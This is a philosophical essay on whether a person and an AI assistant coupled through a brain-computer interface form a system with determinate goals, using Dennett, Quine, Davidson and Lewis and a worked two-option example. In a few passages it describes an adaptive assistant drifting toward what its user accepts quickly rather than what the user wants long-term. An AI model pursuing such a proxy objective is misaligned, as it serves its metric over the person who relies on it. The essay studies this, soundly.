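# Does a coupled human-AI system have determinate goals? The intentional stance and rival interpretations

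## The question and the ideas it rests on

A brain-computer interface records activity in a person's brain and turns it into words, cursor movements or other actions. In some recent interfaces, an AI system does much of this work, filling in what the recording leaves uncertain, so the output depends on both the person and the AI. A person and an AI that together produce a single stream of behaviour form a coupled system, or composite, and are its components. The question of what such a composite is trying to achieve may not have one right answer.

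One such system belongs to a man in his forties with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that has paralysed him and made his speech very hard to understand. Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues (2026), in *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface*, followed his use of it for nearly two years. Four small arrays of electrodes sit in the part of his brain that controls speech. When he tries to speak, a neural network converts the recorded activity into probabilities for the sounds of English every 80 milliseconds. Language models then search a vocabulary of more than 125,000 words for the most likely sequence. He communicated 183,060 sentences this way and kept a full-time job.

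The system chooses the likeliest sentence based partly on his brain activity and partly on how English sentences usually go, so it can produce a grammatical sentence that he did not quite mean. For example, he rated "he was also creating a video game for killer whales" as only mostly correct. Over the whole period he accepted 53.3% of the sentences as they stood, corrected another 12.9% on screen and rated 26.1% mostly correct. When researchers gave him sentences to copy, they could count the errors themselves, and the best word accuracy was above 99%. In his own conversations nobody else knew what he had tried to say, so Card and colleagues could not independently check his ratings.

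Few people would doubt what this man's system is for, because he can read and change the text, and the output is right if it matches what he tried to say. Other arrangements leave more to the AI. Tangermann's *Nonverbal Neuralink Patient Is Using Brain Implant and Grok to Generate Replies* describes Bradford Smith, who also has ALS and controls a cursor through a Neuralink implant. Smith has had the chatbot Grok draft his replies on social media. When a friend wanted gift ideas for a girlfriend who loves horses, Smith chose a joke the AI had written, which suggested a bouquet of carrots.

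The user's and the AI's contributions are even harder to separate when the system produces movement. UCLA's *AI Co-Pilot Boosts Noninvasive Brain-Computer Interface by Interpreting User Intent* (2025) presents a wearable system in which an AI helps to infer what the user intends and to move a robotic arm. One participant used it to move four blocks. Nagarajan points out in *Slow-Fast Brain-Computer Interfaces* (2026) that if such an arm reaches its target because the AI dominated the movement, the score rises but the user's own control becomes unclear. *Fiduciary AI for the Future of Brain-Technology Interactions* (2025) describes a future in which an AI layer continuously reads brain signals and acts on them with little conscious effort from the user. The line between the user's intention and the AI's action may then almost disappear.

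Some people hope to go further and merge with AI. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, once called a merge "probably our best-case scenario" in a post quoted by The Debrief, because he thought two different species would otherwise come into conflict. OpenAI's *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026) announced an investment in a company that aims at "bridging biological and artificial intelligence". But merging only remedies the conflict if the merged whole keeps pursuing what people care about, so anyone who recommends it for that reason assumes that the whole will have goals and that they will be the right ones.

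### The intentional stance

In *Intentional Systems*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett (1971) described what people are doing when they explain behaviour by beliefs and goals. His example is someone playing chess against a computer and trying to predict its next move. The player can do this in three ways, which Dennett called stances.

From the physical stance, the player starts with the machine's physical state and uses the laws of nature to trace the effects of each input through the circuits to the machine's reply. This would work in principle, but there are too many variables to do it in practice. From the design stance, the player ignores the physics, assumes that each part works as designed, and follows the program's instructions. Most people predict what an alarm clock will do this way, without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. The method fails when the object malfunctions,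 so predicting what a clock full of liquid helium will do requires going back to physics.

The best chess programs of 1971 were already too complex for their own designers to predict from the design stance. A player could still do fairly well by asking what the best move would be for an opponent that wanted to win and knew the position. That is the intentional stance. ("Intentional" is a technical term here. It refers to the way beliefs and desires are about something, and has nothing to do with acting on purpose.)

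Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, set out the procedure in order. The observer first decides to treat the object as a rational agent, then works out which beliefs and desires it ought to have, given its place in the world and its purpose. Finally, the observer predicts that the agent will do whatever furthers those desires if those beliefs are true. Suppose a mouse can see a cat at the hole on the left and cheese at the hole on the right. It ought to believe that the cat and the cheese are there, and it ought to want to eat and to stay alive, so even an observer who has never studied mice can predict that it will go right.

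Dennett gave rules for working out what an agent ought to believe and desire. The observer credits the agent with all the true beliefs that its experience has made available and that matter to its interests. Attributing a false belief requires a special explanation of how it arose. People start with basic desires, such as those for survival, food, comfort and the absence of pain, and then acquire desires for whatever they believe to be the best means to these. The observer begins by assuming that the agent is perfectly rational and lowers that estimate where the agent's conduct requires it.

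The rules for attributing beliefs and the rules for attributing desires depend on each other. A mouse that runs towards the cat might want cheese and be mistaken about where it is, or it might know exactly where the cat is and want to die. Dennett accepted this circularity. He thought the choice between such interpretations was constrained only by the creature's evident needs, the regularities in its behaviour and the assumption that natural selection has designed it well.

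It is less clear what a human-AI composite ought to want. The person has needs and the AI has an objective, but natural selection has not shaped the two as a unit. Engineers have, and their intentions could be used to decide what the composite ought to want, but those intentions may differ from what it has adapted towards. Nagarajan describes how an assistant that keeps adjusting to its user can come to favour whatever the user accepts quickly or finds easy, and drift away from what the user wants in the long run. An observer will then reach different conclusions about which desires the composite ought to have, depending on whether they start from the user's interests or from the quantity the assistant has learned to increase.

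The intentional stance must also supply predictive power that the observer did not already have, or it would be too easy to apply. Dennett pointed out that one could treat the lectern in his lecture room as a rational agent that believes it stands at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there. The prediction that it will stay put always comes true, but it is worthless because everyone already knew what the lectern would do and made up beliefs and desires to match.

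Dennett changed his view of what follows when the intentional stance works. In 1971 he claimed only that ascribing beliefs and desires to the chess computer helps to predict it, and he put aside the question of whether it really had them. Ten years later he held that anything whose behaviour this strategy predicts reliably and in quantity is a believer in the fullest sense. On this later view, to believe something is to be a system whose most predictive interpretation includes that belief. Observers can choose whether to adopt the stance, but how well it works is an objective fact, so Dennett did not think his view made belief a matter of taste. In his example, Martian physicists who could predict every movement of a stockbroker's fingers would still miss something real if they failed to notice that countless other movements would have placed the same order.

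### Goals, policies and interpretations

A goal is an outcome that a system acts to bring about, given what it believes. A policy is a rule that specifies what a system does in each situation, or how probably it does it. It describes the system's behaviour but not the reasons for it. A utility function, or reward function, represents a goal in numbers, with higher numbers for what the system wants more. An interpretation is a complete assignment of beliefs and goals to a system, which an observer uses to explain and predict what it does. An interpretation yields a policy when combined with an assumption about how rationally the system acts. Several interpretations may yield the same policy, so one can't always work back from a policy to a single interpretation.

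Interpretivism is the view that for a system to have a goal is for the best interpretation of it to ascribe that goal. Dennett's formula is about belief, but extending it to goals is a small step because his procedure assigns beliefs and desires together. On the rival view, a goal is something inside the system that is either there or not, and behaviour is only evidence from which observers make better or worse guesses about it. Interpretivists do not think there is a further hidden item of this kind, so it matters a good deal to them whether there is a single best interpretation.

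### The two-option case

Suppose a person who has an implant works with an AI assistant to make a hundred choices, each between two options. Each time, the implant's signal correctly shows which option the person wants. The assistant recommends whichever option scores higher on its own objective, such as quick acceptance. The interface takes in the signal and the recommendation and produces one output, and neither component has a veto.

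In 90 of the choices the signal and the recommendation agree, and the output matches both. The other 10 are conflict cases, in which the person's goals and the AI's goals favour different options. The output follows the person in five of these and the AI in five. Investigators look for a difference between the two groups, such as the time of day, the subject of the choice or the strength of the signal, and find none.

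There are at least four things one could say about what the composite is after.

| | Interpretation | Prediction when signal and recommendation agree | Prediction in a conflict case |
|---|---|---|---|
| H | One agent that pursues what the person wants | The agreed option | The person's option |
| A | One agent that pursues what the assistant's objective favours | The agreed option | The assistant's option |
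| J | One agent that pursues both and is indifferent when they conflict | The agreed option | Either option, with probability 1/2 each |
| T | Two agents, with a coin toss when they disagree | The agreed option | Either option, with probability 1/2 each |

H is right about 95 choices, the 90 agreed ones and the five conflict cases in which the output followed the person. A is also right about 95, the same 90 and the other five conflict cases. Since there are only two options, exactly one of H and A is right in each conflict case. Because their totals are equal, an observer can't choose between them by counting successes.

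J and T are more closely related than that, because both can be built from the same two utility functions. Let $u_H$ give 1 to the option the person wants and 0 to the other, and let $u_A$ do the same for the option the assistant recommends. J's single agent maximises the sum $u_H + u_A$. When signal and recommendation agree, one option scores 2 and the other 0, so the agent takes the agreed one. When they conflict, both options score 1. Indifference does not determine the odds, so J also needs the assumption that the agent picks each option half the time. T instead has two agents, one with $u_H$ and one with $u_A$, and a fair coin toss determines whose choice is carried out. When the agents agree, the coin makes no difference, and when they disagree, each option again has a probability of 1/2.

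So J and T give the same probability to every choice, and both give the whole run of outputs a probability of $(1/2)^{10}$, or 1 in 1,024. They ascribe different goals, and even different numbers of agents, but they yield the same policy, so further choices of this kind could not favour one over the other.

Whether H and A do worse than J and T, given that each is wrong five times, depends largely on how one counts. J and T make no mistakes in the conflict cases because they don't predict a particular option there. Someone who had to pick an option using either one would be right about five times in ten, for an expected total of 95, the same as H and A. Another test is how probable each interpretation makes the actual outputs. H must then allow for slips, since without them it gives the outputs a probability of zero. With a slip rate of 5% across all hundred choices, H makes the outputs about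 400,000 times less probable than J or T does. But a defender of H can reply that the composite slips only in conflict cases, and does so half the time, in which case H gives exactly the same probabilities as J and T. A defender of A can make the same reply. Some will find it reasonable, and others will say that a goal which fails half the time in exactly the cases that test it is not really a goal. The hundred choices cannot settle this disagreement, because it is about what an interpretation may count as an error.

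Ten conflict cases are also too few to establish the policy. A fair coin gives an exact five-five split about a quarter of the time, but an interface that favoured the person 70% of the time would also give one in about one run out of ten. Suppose, then, that the split stays even over much longer runs, so that the policy itself is no longer in doubt. One of the four interpretations may still be true, even if the behaviour doesn't show which. Or there may be nothing about the composite that makes any one of them true rather than the others.

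## What it means for a goal to be indeterminate

The evidence underdetermines a system's goals if one interpretation of them is true but the evidence does not show which. The goals are indeterminate if no fact, known or unknown, makes one interpretation true and its rivals false. More evidence may resolve underdetermination but not indeterminacy, because there is no further fact for it to reveal.

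A question can have an answer that no amount of data would reveal. *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* (Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein, 2022) describes two worlds in which it rains on about half of all days. In one, every day has a 50% chance of rain. In the other, God picked the rainy days at random before time began, so the chance on any given day is either 0 or 1. An observer could not tell which world they were in from any weather record, however long. Yet if God did pick the days, someone who says that every day has a 50% chance of rain is wrong.

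The two-option case contains some ordinary underdetermination. Ten conflict cases were too few to establish how often the interface favours the person, but a longer run would settle that. The composite's goals are harder to classify. The candidates were H (one agent that wants what the person wants), A (one agent that wants what the assistant's objective favours), J (one agent with both goals) and T (two agents and a coin toss). If a goal is an item inside the system, one of these may be true even though no output reveals it, as with God's choice of days. If there is no such item, then given the same outputs, the question of which of these is true may have no answer. So deciding whether the goals are underdetermined or indeterminate requires a view about what it is to have a goal, as well as the outputs.

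### Quine's rabbit

The idea of indeterminacy comes from the philosopher W. V. O. Quine. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* sets out his argument. In it, a linguist arrives among people whose language no outsider knows. When a rabbit runs past, one of them says "Gavagai". The linguist guesses that this means "rabbit" and tests the guess by pointing at things and asking "Gavagai?" The speaker says yes to another rabbit and no to an owl.

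A second linguist guesses that "gavagai" means "undetached rabbit part", such as an ear that is still on the rabbit. Wherever there is a rabbit, there is an undetached part of one, so every yes or no answer that supports the translation "rabbit" supports this one equally well.

The linguists can't settle this by pointing to the ear, then to the foot, and asking whether this gavagai is the same as that one. A yes would suggest whole rabbits, since an ear and a foot are different parts, but the question relies on a translation of the native phrase for "is the same as". If that phrase means "is part of the same rabbit as", a yes fits both translations of gavagai. Each linguist can keep one dictionary entry by adjusting another. Gareth Evans and Jerry Fodor developed more careful versions of this test, and other philosophers replied that a sufficiently strange translation can always be made to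 fit the answers.

So far this shows only that the evidence leaves the translation open. Noam Chomsky objected that the same is true of every scientific theory, and nobody concludes that there is no fact about tables and trees. Quine answered that translation stays open even after scientists have adopted a theory of nature. Accepting a theory of nature settles what tables and trees there are, even if the theory goes beyond the evidence. But two linguists can accept the same theory, agree on every physical fact about the speaker, and still translate him differently. Quine held that the physical facts fix all the facts there are, so if they leave the translation open, there is no fact about which linguist is right. "Rabbit" is still the sensible choice in practice because it makes conversation easier, but on Quine's view that doesn't make it the true one.

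Quine's argument depends on the claim that the only physical facts that bear on meaning are facts about what speakers are disposed to say and to agree to. Anyone who thinks that something else helps to fix meaning can accept his rabbit example and still reject his conclusion.

An argument about goals will need a similar assumption, but it doesn't need Quine's thesis about language. Bennett (1993), in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, rejects that thesis. He points out that sentences have separately meaningful parts and thoughts do not, so linguistic meaning could be fairly determinate even if thoughts are not. But he agrees with Dennett about thoughts and wants. If no evidence settles which of two things an animal believes, Bennett denies that one of them is right but unknowable.

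### Vagueness, notation, mixtures and having no goals

Apart from underdetermination, four other conditions are easy to mistake for indeterminacy.

Some questions lack a clear answer because a word is vague. If an interface sides with the person in 95% of conflicts, most people would agree that it pursues what the person wants. At 50% few would, and at 70% they might hesitate, because nobody has specified how reliably a system must pursue something for it to count as a goal. Stipulating a threshold, say 90%, would remove the hesitation. In the two-option case, that threshold would exclude both H and A, but J and T would remain, and no threshold would separate them. Vagueness also doesn't depend on any particular theory of mind. Bennett notes that even someone who takes thoughts to be wholly inner could hold that some are vague.

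Two interpretations may also differ only in notation. If $u_H$ gives the person's option 10 points instead of 1, it still ranks the options in the same order, so it describes the same goal. H and A differ in more than notation, because in a conflict case H ranks first the option that A ranks last. J and T do too, although they use the same two utility functions and "one agent with two goals" can sound like another way of saying "two agents with one goal each". Their predictions would differ if the interface could offer a third option that was second best for both the person and the assistant. J's single agent, which adds up the two utilities, might take it. T's agents never would, because each would choose its own favourite and the coin would decide between them.

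A mixture of goals can be determinate. Someone who wants to see friends and also to save money has two definite desires, even if nobody can predict which one they will act on that evening. Likewise, if J is true and its rivals are false, the composite has a determinate goal with two parts. J even fixes how much each part counts. If the person's wishes counted 10% more than the assistant's objective, the person's option would score 1.1 against 1 in every conflict, and J's agent would always take it. An observer who sees an even split can therefore infer something quite precise about the mixture, provided that the composite is one agent with a combined goal. The composite's goal is indeterminate only if nothing makes J true rather than T.

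Finally, a system may have no goals. Bennett proposes a test for this, the unity condition. If a sea creature waves its tentacles towards its mouth whenever it detects a certain chemical, that rule covers all the relevant behaviour, and saying that the creature wants food adds nothing. Another animal may get food in many ways, in response to many sights and smells, and these episodes may have nothing in common except that each tends to bring it food. Bennett argues that an observer is entitled to say that an animal wants food only in the second case. He thinks a thermostat fails this test, although Dennett was willing to treat thermostats as having beliefs and desires.

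The interface in the two-option case fails this test too. When both inputs name the same option, it passes that option on; otherwise it picks one at random. That rule describes everything it does. But the composite also includes the person, whose signals come from wants about meals, messages and visitors, which no single kind of stimulus links. So there is some reason to ascribe goals to the composite as a whole. If there were none, the composite would determinately have no goals. For its goals to be indeterminate, at least one interpretation that ascribes a goal to it must be good enough to compete with its rivals.

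### Davidson's temperature scales and Dennett's bets

Donald Davidson agreed with Quine that rival interpretations can fit all the evidence, but he thought this was harmless. Air at 0 degrees Celsius is also at 32 degrees Fahrenheit, and nobody concludes from this that temperature is unreal. In his view, rival interpretations are different ways of recording the same facts about a person, and an interpreter only has to choose one and use it consistently.

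Davidson took the same view of a case in which the interpretations seem to disagree. In the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, a speaker calls emeralds "blue". One interpreter decides that she means green, so her remark is true. Another decides that she means blue and is mistaken about the colour of emeralds. Both can make sense of everything she says, and Davidson thought nothing in the world favours either. But her remark is true on one interpretation and false on the other. Readings in Celsius and Fahrenheit never conflict in that way, so the comparison already looks strained.

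In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) starts with a printed frame of 900 dots that form black and white bars, with random specks scattered over them. One could describe the frame by listing every dot or by saying "bars, ten dots wide, except for the following dots", which is shorter as long as there are not too many exceptions. For Dennett, a pattern is real if it allows a description shorter than the full list, whether or not anyone has noticed the pattern.

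Dennett holds that two people can see different patterns in the same dots and neither need be wrong. If Jones and Brown bet on what comes next, each using his own pattern, each sets his odds to allow for the errors he expects. If both patterns are real, both men make money. Brown's pattern may be more complicated but have fewer exceptions, and he may say that Jones is treating part of the pattern as noise. Jones can reply that his own rule is so much easier to apply that he places more bets and earns just as much.

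Dennett then applies this to a person. Brown and Jones each interpret a woman named Ella. They agree about the general shape of her beliefs and desires but not about every detail, and they bet on what she will do. They often make the same prediction, which may be right or wrong. When their predictions differ, one of them wins. If both win some of these bets, and neither can find a pattern in the wins that would help him improve his interpretation, Dennett thinks the wins may give no reason to call either interpretation closer to the truth.

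The disagreements can be serious. Suppose Brown predicts that Ella will decide to kill herself, Jones predicts that she will not, and she does. Dennett argues that this does not establish that Brown understood her and Jones did not. Jones always expected to be wrong some of the time and counts this as one of those times. Brown did the same when he wrongly predicted whether Ella would order the steak or the lobster. If such mistakes did not refute Brown's interpretation, this one need not refute Jones's.

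Dennett accepts that the evidence must swing towards Brown's interpretation in the seconds before Ella acts. He says this does not decide the matter, because anyone who follows events in such detail has left the intentional stance for the design or the physical stance. Jones and Brown had both agreed to treat such details as noise, because they could predict quickly and with little effort by ignoring them. Signs of a mistake usually appear just before it, and they count against Jones's interpretation no more than the mistake itself does.

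Dennett thinks that some interpretations are simply wrong, which keeps this view from being too generous. Suppose Jones insisted that Ella did not mean to die, because she thought the bullets were chocolates wrapped in foil, and then explained that belief by a fantasy, and the fantasy by something else. Each addition needs another to support it. Dennett calls this a "Pickwickian explosion" and takes it as a sign that the interpretation has failed. Other interpretations fail because they do not predict, as with astrology, which Dennett remarks nobody has got rich by betting on. Jones's actual interpretation survives because it predicts Ella well over the long run and he accepts his losses without inventing stories to explain them away.

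The importance of a suicide does not make it better evidence than a lunch order, but Jones still faces an objection because a wish to die would normally show itself in other ways too. Ella might cancel plans or give away her belongings. If Jones did not ascribe that wish, he should also have been wrong about many of these smaller things, and his track record would not equal Brown's. Dennett's example works only if Jones predicted them about as well as Brown did. Dennett does not fully describe such a person and argues only that there could be one.

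On Dennett's view, two interpretations could ascribe substantially different beliefs and desires, and even predict different actions, with no deeper fact to decide between them. The observer would have to choose on practical grounds. Dennett goes further here than Davidson, who holds that the choice makes no difference to what anyone says about the person.

In a footnote, Dennett gives another example that is closer to the two-option case. Two people agree exactly on what a machine will do but disagree about which program it is running. Both think it sometimes makes errors, but they disagree about which actions are errors. Dennett says there is no answer to which program it is really running. Similarly, defenders of H and A who both allow for slips in half of the conflict cases make the same predictions, but each counts as slips the five outputs that the other counts as successes.

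### The central argument

The argument that some coupled systems have no determinate goals has two premises.

1. All there is to having a goal is that the best interpretation ascribes it.
2. For some coupled systems, interpretations that ascribe different goals tie as best.

So there is no fact about which goals those systems have.

Taken literally, premise 1 gives the wrong result in a tie. If two interpretations are equally good, there is no single best one, so premise 1 implies that the system definitely has no goals, not that its goals are indeterminate. Byrne shows how to avoid this in *Interpretivism*. He imagines an ideal interpreter who knows all the relevant evidence and never misapplies the rules of interpretation. When the evidence leaves open whether someone believes something, this interpreter should report that it is indeterminate whether the person believes it, rather than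 pick a side.

For goals, this means that a system has a goal if every best interpretation ascribes it and lacks the goal if none does. If only some ascribe it, there is no fact about whether the system has it.

On this reading, the conclusion follows from the premises. If a system's best interpretations are tied, and one ascribes a goal that another does not, then it can't be a fact that the system has the goal, since that would require all the best interpretations to ascribe it. It also can't be a fact that the system lacks the goal, since that would require none of them to ascribe it. By Premise 1, nothing else could settle the question.

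The conclusion applies only to the goals on which the tied interpretations differ, not to the composite's policy. There may be a fact about how often the composite sides with the person even if there is no fact about what its goal is.

To reject premise 1, a critic must name something besides interpretation that makes it true that a system has one goal rather than another. Dennett says realists treat having a belief like having a virus, as a matter of what is inside the believer. A realist about goals would have to say what the inner item is and why it amounts to that goal and not another.

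Byrne attacks the premise with an example about belief. A walker glimpses a rabbit in the grass, gives no sign of having seen it and soon forgets it. For a moment the walker definitely believed there was a rabbit ahead. But an interpreter who knew only how the walker actually moved would have no reason to ascribe that belief, and might well deny it.

An obvious repair is to also tell the interpreter what the walker would have done in other situations. For example, the walker would have mentioned the rabbit if a rabbit hunter had come along the path just then. Byrne objects that no ordinary interpreter knows so much about what people would do in situations that never arise. If the appeal of premise 1 comes from the way people actually interpret each other, the repair loses that appeal. This seems to weaken the case for the premise, but it doesn't show that the repaired version is false. Byrne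 says that he is not arguing against the idea that what people would do fixes their states of mind. The repair also makes premise 2 harder to establish, because the tied interpretations must now fit everything the system would do equally well, not only what it has done.

A critic of premise 2 must show that no coupled system has tied interpretations, because one such system is enough to support the premise. The critic therefore needs a standard that always ranks one interpretation above the rest, and a reason to think the ranking reflects facts about the system rather than the observer's convenience. The philosopher David Lewis thought that something like this would always be available. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he held that if two interpretations perfectly met every known requirement but ascribed radically different beliefs and desires, philosophers had simply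 not yet found all the requirements. He also thought that nobody had produced a convincing example of such a tie. He is right about the lack of an example, since Ella is imaginary and Dennett does not describe her in enough detail for anyone to check. His claim about undiscovered requirements remains unproven until someone finds the missing one.

### Whether equal accuracy makes a tie

Premise 2 is that interpretations tie as best. In the two-option case, H and A are each right about 95 choices out of 100, but equal totals don't guarantee that they tie as best. Suppose the person prevailed in every morning conflict and the assistant in every afternoon conflict. H and A would still be right about 95 choices each, but an interpretation on which the composite serves the person until noon and the assistant afterwards would be right about all 100, so neither H nor A would be best.

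The investigators looked for a difference of this kind and found none. They could have checked other features, such as the weather or the length of the previous message, but with only ten conflict cases, a long enough search will find something by luck. If a feature is present or absent at random in each case, it has a 1 in 512 chance of perfectly separating the two groups of five. Someone who checked 355 such independent features would be more likely than not to find one that did. A pattern in the misses is therefore weak evidence until it has predicted new cases.

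Even without such a pattern, frequent disagreement between two equally accurate predictors shows that at least one of them can be improved. Roth and colleagues prove this for models that assign probabilities to events. They collect the cases in which one model gives a notably higher probability than the other, then compare each model's average forecast for those cases with how often the event occurred. The two averages differ, so at least one must be wrong. Shifting the mistaken model's forecasts for those cases to the right average makes it more accurate. Repeating the procedure soon brings the models into agreement on almost all cases.

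Suppose a much longer version of the two-option case has a thousand conflict cases, half of which go each way. H gives a probability of 1 that the output will follow the person in a conflict, and A gives a probability of 0. Changing both forecasts to 1/2 lowers the average squared error of each in these cases from 0.5 to 0.25, and gives H and A the same forecasts that J and T made from the start. So if an interpretation includes its forecasts, the original H and A were never tied as best, because J and T were better than both.

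This causes some trouble for Dennett's example of Brown and Jones. If they often disagree about what Ella will have for lunch, and each wins half the time, each can improve his predictions by being less confident whenever the other disagrees. Dennett's condition that neither man can learn anything from the pattern of victories is therefore harder to meet than it looks. The trouble is smaller for his most dramatic example, a suicide, because it happens once and does not belong to a large group of disputed cases. Roth and colleagues discuss a similar case, in which two models agree about 99% of people but not about a man called Kasey. They can promise that few people are like Kasey, but they say they can tell him nothing about his true probability.

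Dennett could also reply that a corrected forecast may no longer be an interpretation. The method works because it allows the corrected model to take any form. If models must be of a particular kind, such as simple decision trees, equally accurate models can continue to disagree. Interpretations are limited in a similar way, since they must describe an agent whose actions make sense given its beliefs and desires, which a list of adjusted odds for Ella's lunches does not do. So Brown and Jones might adjust their bets but keep their different accounts of what she wants, and those accounts might remain tied among the ones that make sense of her. This reply fails for H and A in the two-option case, because J and T already give the corrected forecasts and are interpretations too.

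Two observers of the composite could also reconcile their forecasts without agreeing on its goals. *Reconciling Predictive Multiplicity in Practice* (2025) describes an extension of the method that makes two models agree on the best action as well as on the probabilities. The observers could agree on both and still disagree about whether the composite is one agent or two.

This makes J and T better support for premise 2 than H and A, at least while the interface offers only two options. J's probability for each output is the same as T's, so they predict equally well in any group of cases. Suppose the investigators found that the person prevails in the morning and the assistant in the afternoon. J's defender could then say that the single agent is indifferent in a conflict and chooses by the time of day. T's defender could say that the two agents settle their disagreements by the time of day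 instead of by a coin toss. Both interpretations would improve by the same amount, so no pattern in this interface's outputs could favour one over the other.

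## What could make one interpretation the right one

No pattern in the interface's outputs can favour J (one agent with both goals) over T (two agents and a coin toss). But predicting outputs is only part of what makes an interpretation good. Philosophers have proposed other standards, and if these always rank one interpretation above its rivals, premise 2 is false.

### Davidson's speaker and Lewis's Karl

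Davidson set out the problem of "radical interpretation" in 1973. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson* describes it, an interpreter who knows nothing of a speaker's language can tell which sentences she holds true and in what circumstances. Suppose she says "Es regnet" whenever it rains near her. She holds the sentence true partly because of what it means and partly because of what she believes about the weather, and the interpreter needs to know one to work out the other. Amoretti, De Caro and Ervas, in *One Hundred Years of Donald Davidson*, describe this as a circle, which Davidson breaks by holding belief fixed. The interpreter assumes that the speaker believes what he would believe in her place, that it is raining, and works out the meaning from there. He also assumes that she reasons logically. Davidson thinks this assumption is necessary, because a creature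 without a good deal of consistency would have no thoughts to interpret.

In *Radical Interpretation*, Lewis (1974) broadened the problem. His interpreter has to find the beliefs, desires and meanings of a man called Karl, starting with every physical fact about him, including how he moves, what light and sound reach him, what each of his parts is doing, his past, and what he would do if things were different. Lewis was asking how far these facts determine what Karl wants, not how anyone could find it out. He assumed that two physically identical Karls could not differ in their beliefs or desires.

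This assumption matters for premise 2. If Lewis's interpreter knows every physical fact and two interpretations still tie, no hidden fact remains to break the tie, so the result is indeterminacy, not just underdetermination. For a coupled system, the interpreter would know every physical fact about the person's brain, the electrodes and the assistant's program, including the whole history of all three.

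### How a false belief can hide a different desire

Suppose a woman takes the left of two cups, one of which holds tea and the other coffee. Let $p$ be the probability she gives to the tea's being on the left. The expected utility of taking the left cup is

$$p \cdot u(\text{tea}) + (1-p) \cdot u(\text{coffee}).$$

Perhaps she wants tea, so that $u(\text{tea}) = 1$ and $u(\text{coffee}) = 0$, and is 90% sure that the tea is on the left. The left cup then scores 0.9 and the right cup 0.1. Or perhaps she wants coffee and is 90% sure that the coffee is on the left. The scores are the same, so she takes the left cup either way.

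If we let her smell the cups, and she switches to the right one because the left smells of coffee, she presumably wanted tea. Someone who insists that she wants coffee can still say that she mistakes the smell of coffee for the smell of tea. But that is a strange belief, and they may have to attribute another one to her after each new test.

In *New Work for a Theory of Universals* (1983), Lewis argued that such adjustments can always preserve the fit. His simplified interpretation gives each possible world, meaning each complete way things might be, a probability and a number for how much the subject values it. Whatever evidence the subject receives, it should then do whatever has the highest expected value. Lewis then considered worlds that are alike in everything the subject ever observes or does but differ elsewhere. In the following example, they differ in the fate of some distant strangers.

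| World | Sensible interpretation: probability | Sensible interpretation: value | Swapped interpretation: probability | Swapped interpretation: value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The strangers thrive | 0.6 | 10 | 0.3 | 0 |
| The strangers suffer | 0.3 | 0 | 0.6 | 10 |

Either way, the two worlds have a total probability of 0.9 and contribute $0.6 \times 10 + 0.3 \times 0 = 6$ to the expected value. No evidence the subject could get would distinguish the two worlds, and any action that occurs in one also occurs in the other. So the same actions are best under both interpretations, whatever evidence the subject gets. Yet one interpretation describes a decent person, and the other describes someone who thinks the strangers are probably suffering and is glad of it. Lewis called his simplifications "dire" but doubted that a more realistic model would avoid the problem.

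This argument doesn't support a special claim about coupled systems, because if an interpretation only had to fit behaviour, nobody's desires would be determinate. Lewis took that as a reason to look for other standards an interpretation must meet.

The trade-off also lets a defender of H (one agent that wants what the person wants) explain the slips they have to allow in half of all conflicts. On this reading, the composite wanted to give the person her choice each time but sometimes mistook the assistant's option for it. A defender of A (one agent that wants what the assistant's objective favours) can likewise say that the composite was sometimes wrong about which option scores higher. All four interpretations then predict equally well, and we could choose between them only with a standard for which beliefs and desires to ascribe.

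### Charity, with two bodies of evidence

Under the principle of charity, the interpreter represents Karl as believing and wanting what he ought to believe and want. Lewis preferred a version that allows for the different lives people lead over a crude one that would give Karl the interpreter's own opinions. In Lewis's version, Karl and the interpreter should share roughly the same way of learning from evidence and the same basic values. If Karl's evidence was misleading, the interpreter should attribute to him the errors anyone would have made on that evidence.

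This counts against the repaired H. In the two-option case the implant's signal always shows correctly what the person wants, so the composite had good evidence about her wishes and no good reason to be wrong about them. The repaired A has the same defect if the recommendation is good evidence of which option scores higher. J and T don't require us to attribute such mistakes to the composite.

But this reasoning treats the signal as the composite's evidence, and it is not obvious what counts as such evidence. Suppose the person has heard from a friend that a restaurant has closed, while the assistant has only an old listing that shows it as open. The interface books a table there. If the composite has all the evidence either component has, it booked a table at a restaurant it had good reason to think was closed. If it has only the evidence they share, it made an innocent mistake, but it also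 knows very little about anything. Lewis's principle requires a single life history of evidence, but this composite has both the person's and the assistant's.

In *Radical Misinterpretation*, a defence of Lewis, Elliott (2023) points out that an interpretation has to fit what the subject would do given other evidence, as well as what it actually does. For example, someone who has never met a clown may still be afraid of clowns, because he would run if he saw a red nose and silly shoes. So an interpreter of a human-AI system can consider whether the whole system would act as one informed agent would if only one component received a piece of evidence.

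In the restaurant example, the person would signal against the booking, the assistant would still recommend it, and the output would follow her half the time. A single agent that knew the restaurant was closed would have no reason to book it, whether it cared about her dinner or about quick acceptance. T explains the behaviour easily, because one of its agents knows about the closure and the other does not. J's defender can reply that people also fail to use things they know, and Elliott notes that Lewis allowed for such divided minds. But J's defender has to fall back on this reply whenever the components have different relevant information. Charity therefore favours T somewhat over J in systems like this one, though not in the original two-option case, where neither component is mistaken about its own option.

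### What a composite ought to want

Charity also applies to desires. Lewis allowed for a wide range of tastes but thought, in a passage Elliott quotes, that a basic craving for a saucer of mud would be unintelligible. Dennett's rule of starting from basic needs is similar. Both seem to favour the person, who, unlike the assistant, gets hungry. Her wishes for dinner or a visitor make immediate sense, while a basic desire that somebody accept suggestions quickly is almost as hard to understand as the craving for mud. On this ground H beats A, J and T, since all three ascribe the odd desire to something.

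One might complain that human interpreters are bound to prefer human goals. Lewis anticipated a similar complaint about Karl and answered that interpreters can hardly go by an opinion they don't hold. That is a fair answer about Karl, because everybody agrees that the needs are his. With a composite, people dispute whether the whole has the needs of one of its parts, and it may not, just as a company does not get hungry when its staff do.

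An interpreter who applies Dennett's rule about needs to the composite as a unit could even end up ascribing something close to A. The composite survives only if the person is alive, the assistant works, and the person keeps using it. An assistant that aims at quick acceptance may sustain her use at least as well as one that serves her long-term interests. The rule favours the person only if the interpreter has already decided that the composite is, in effect, the person with some equipment. That may be the right view of many interfaces, but it needs an argument that the rule does not supply.

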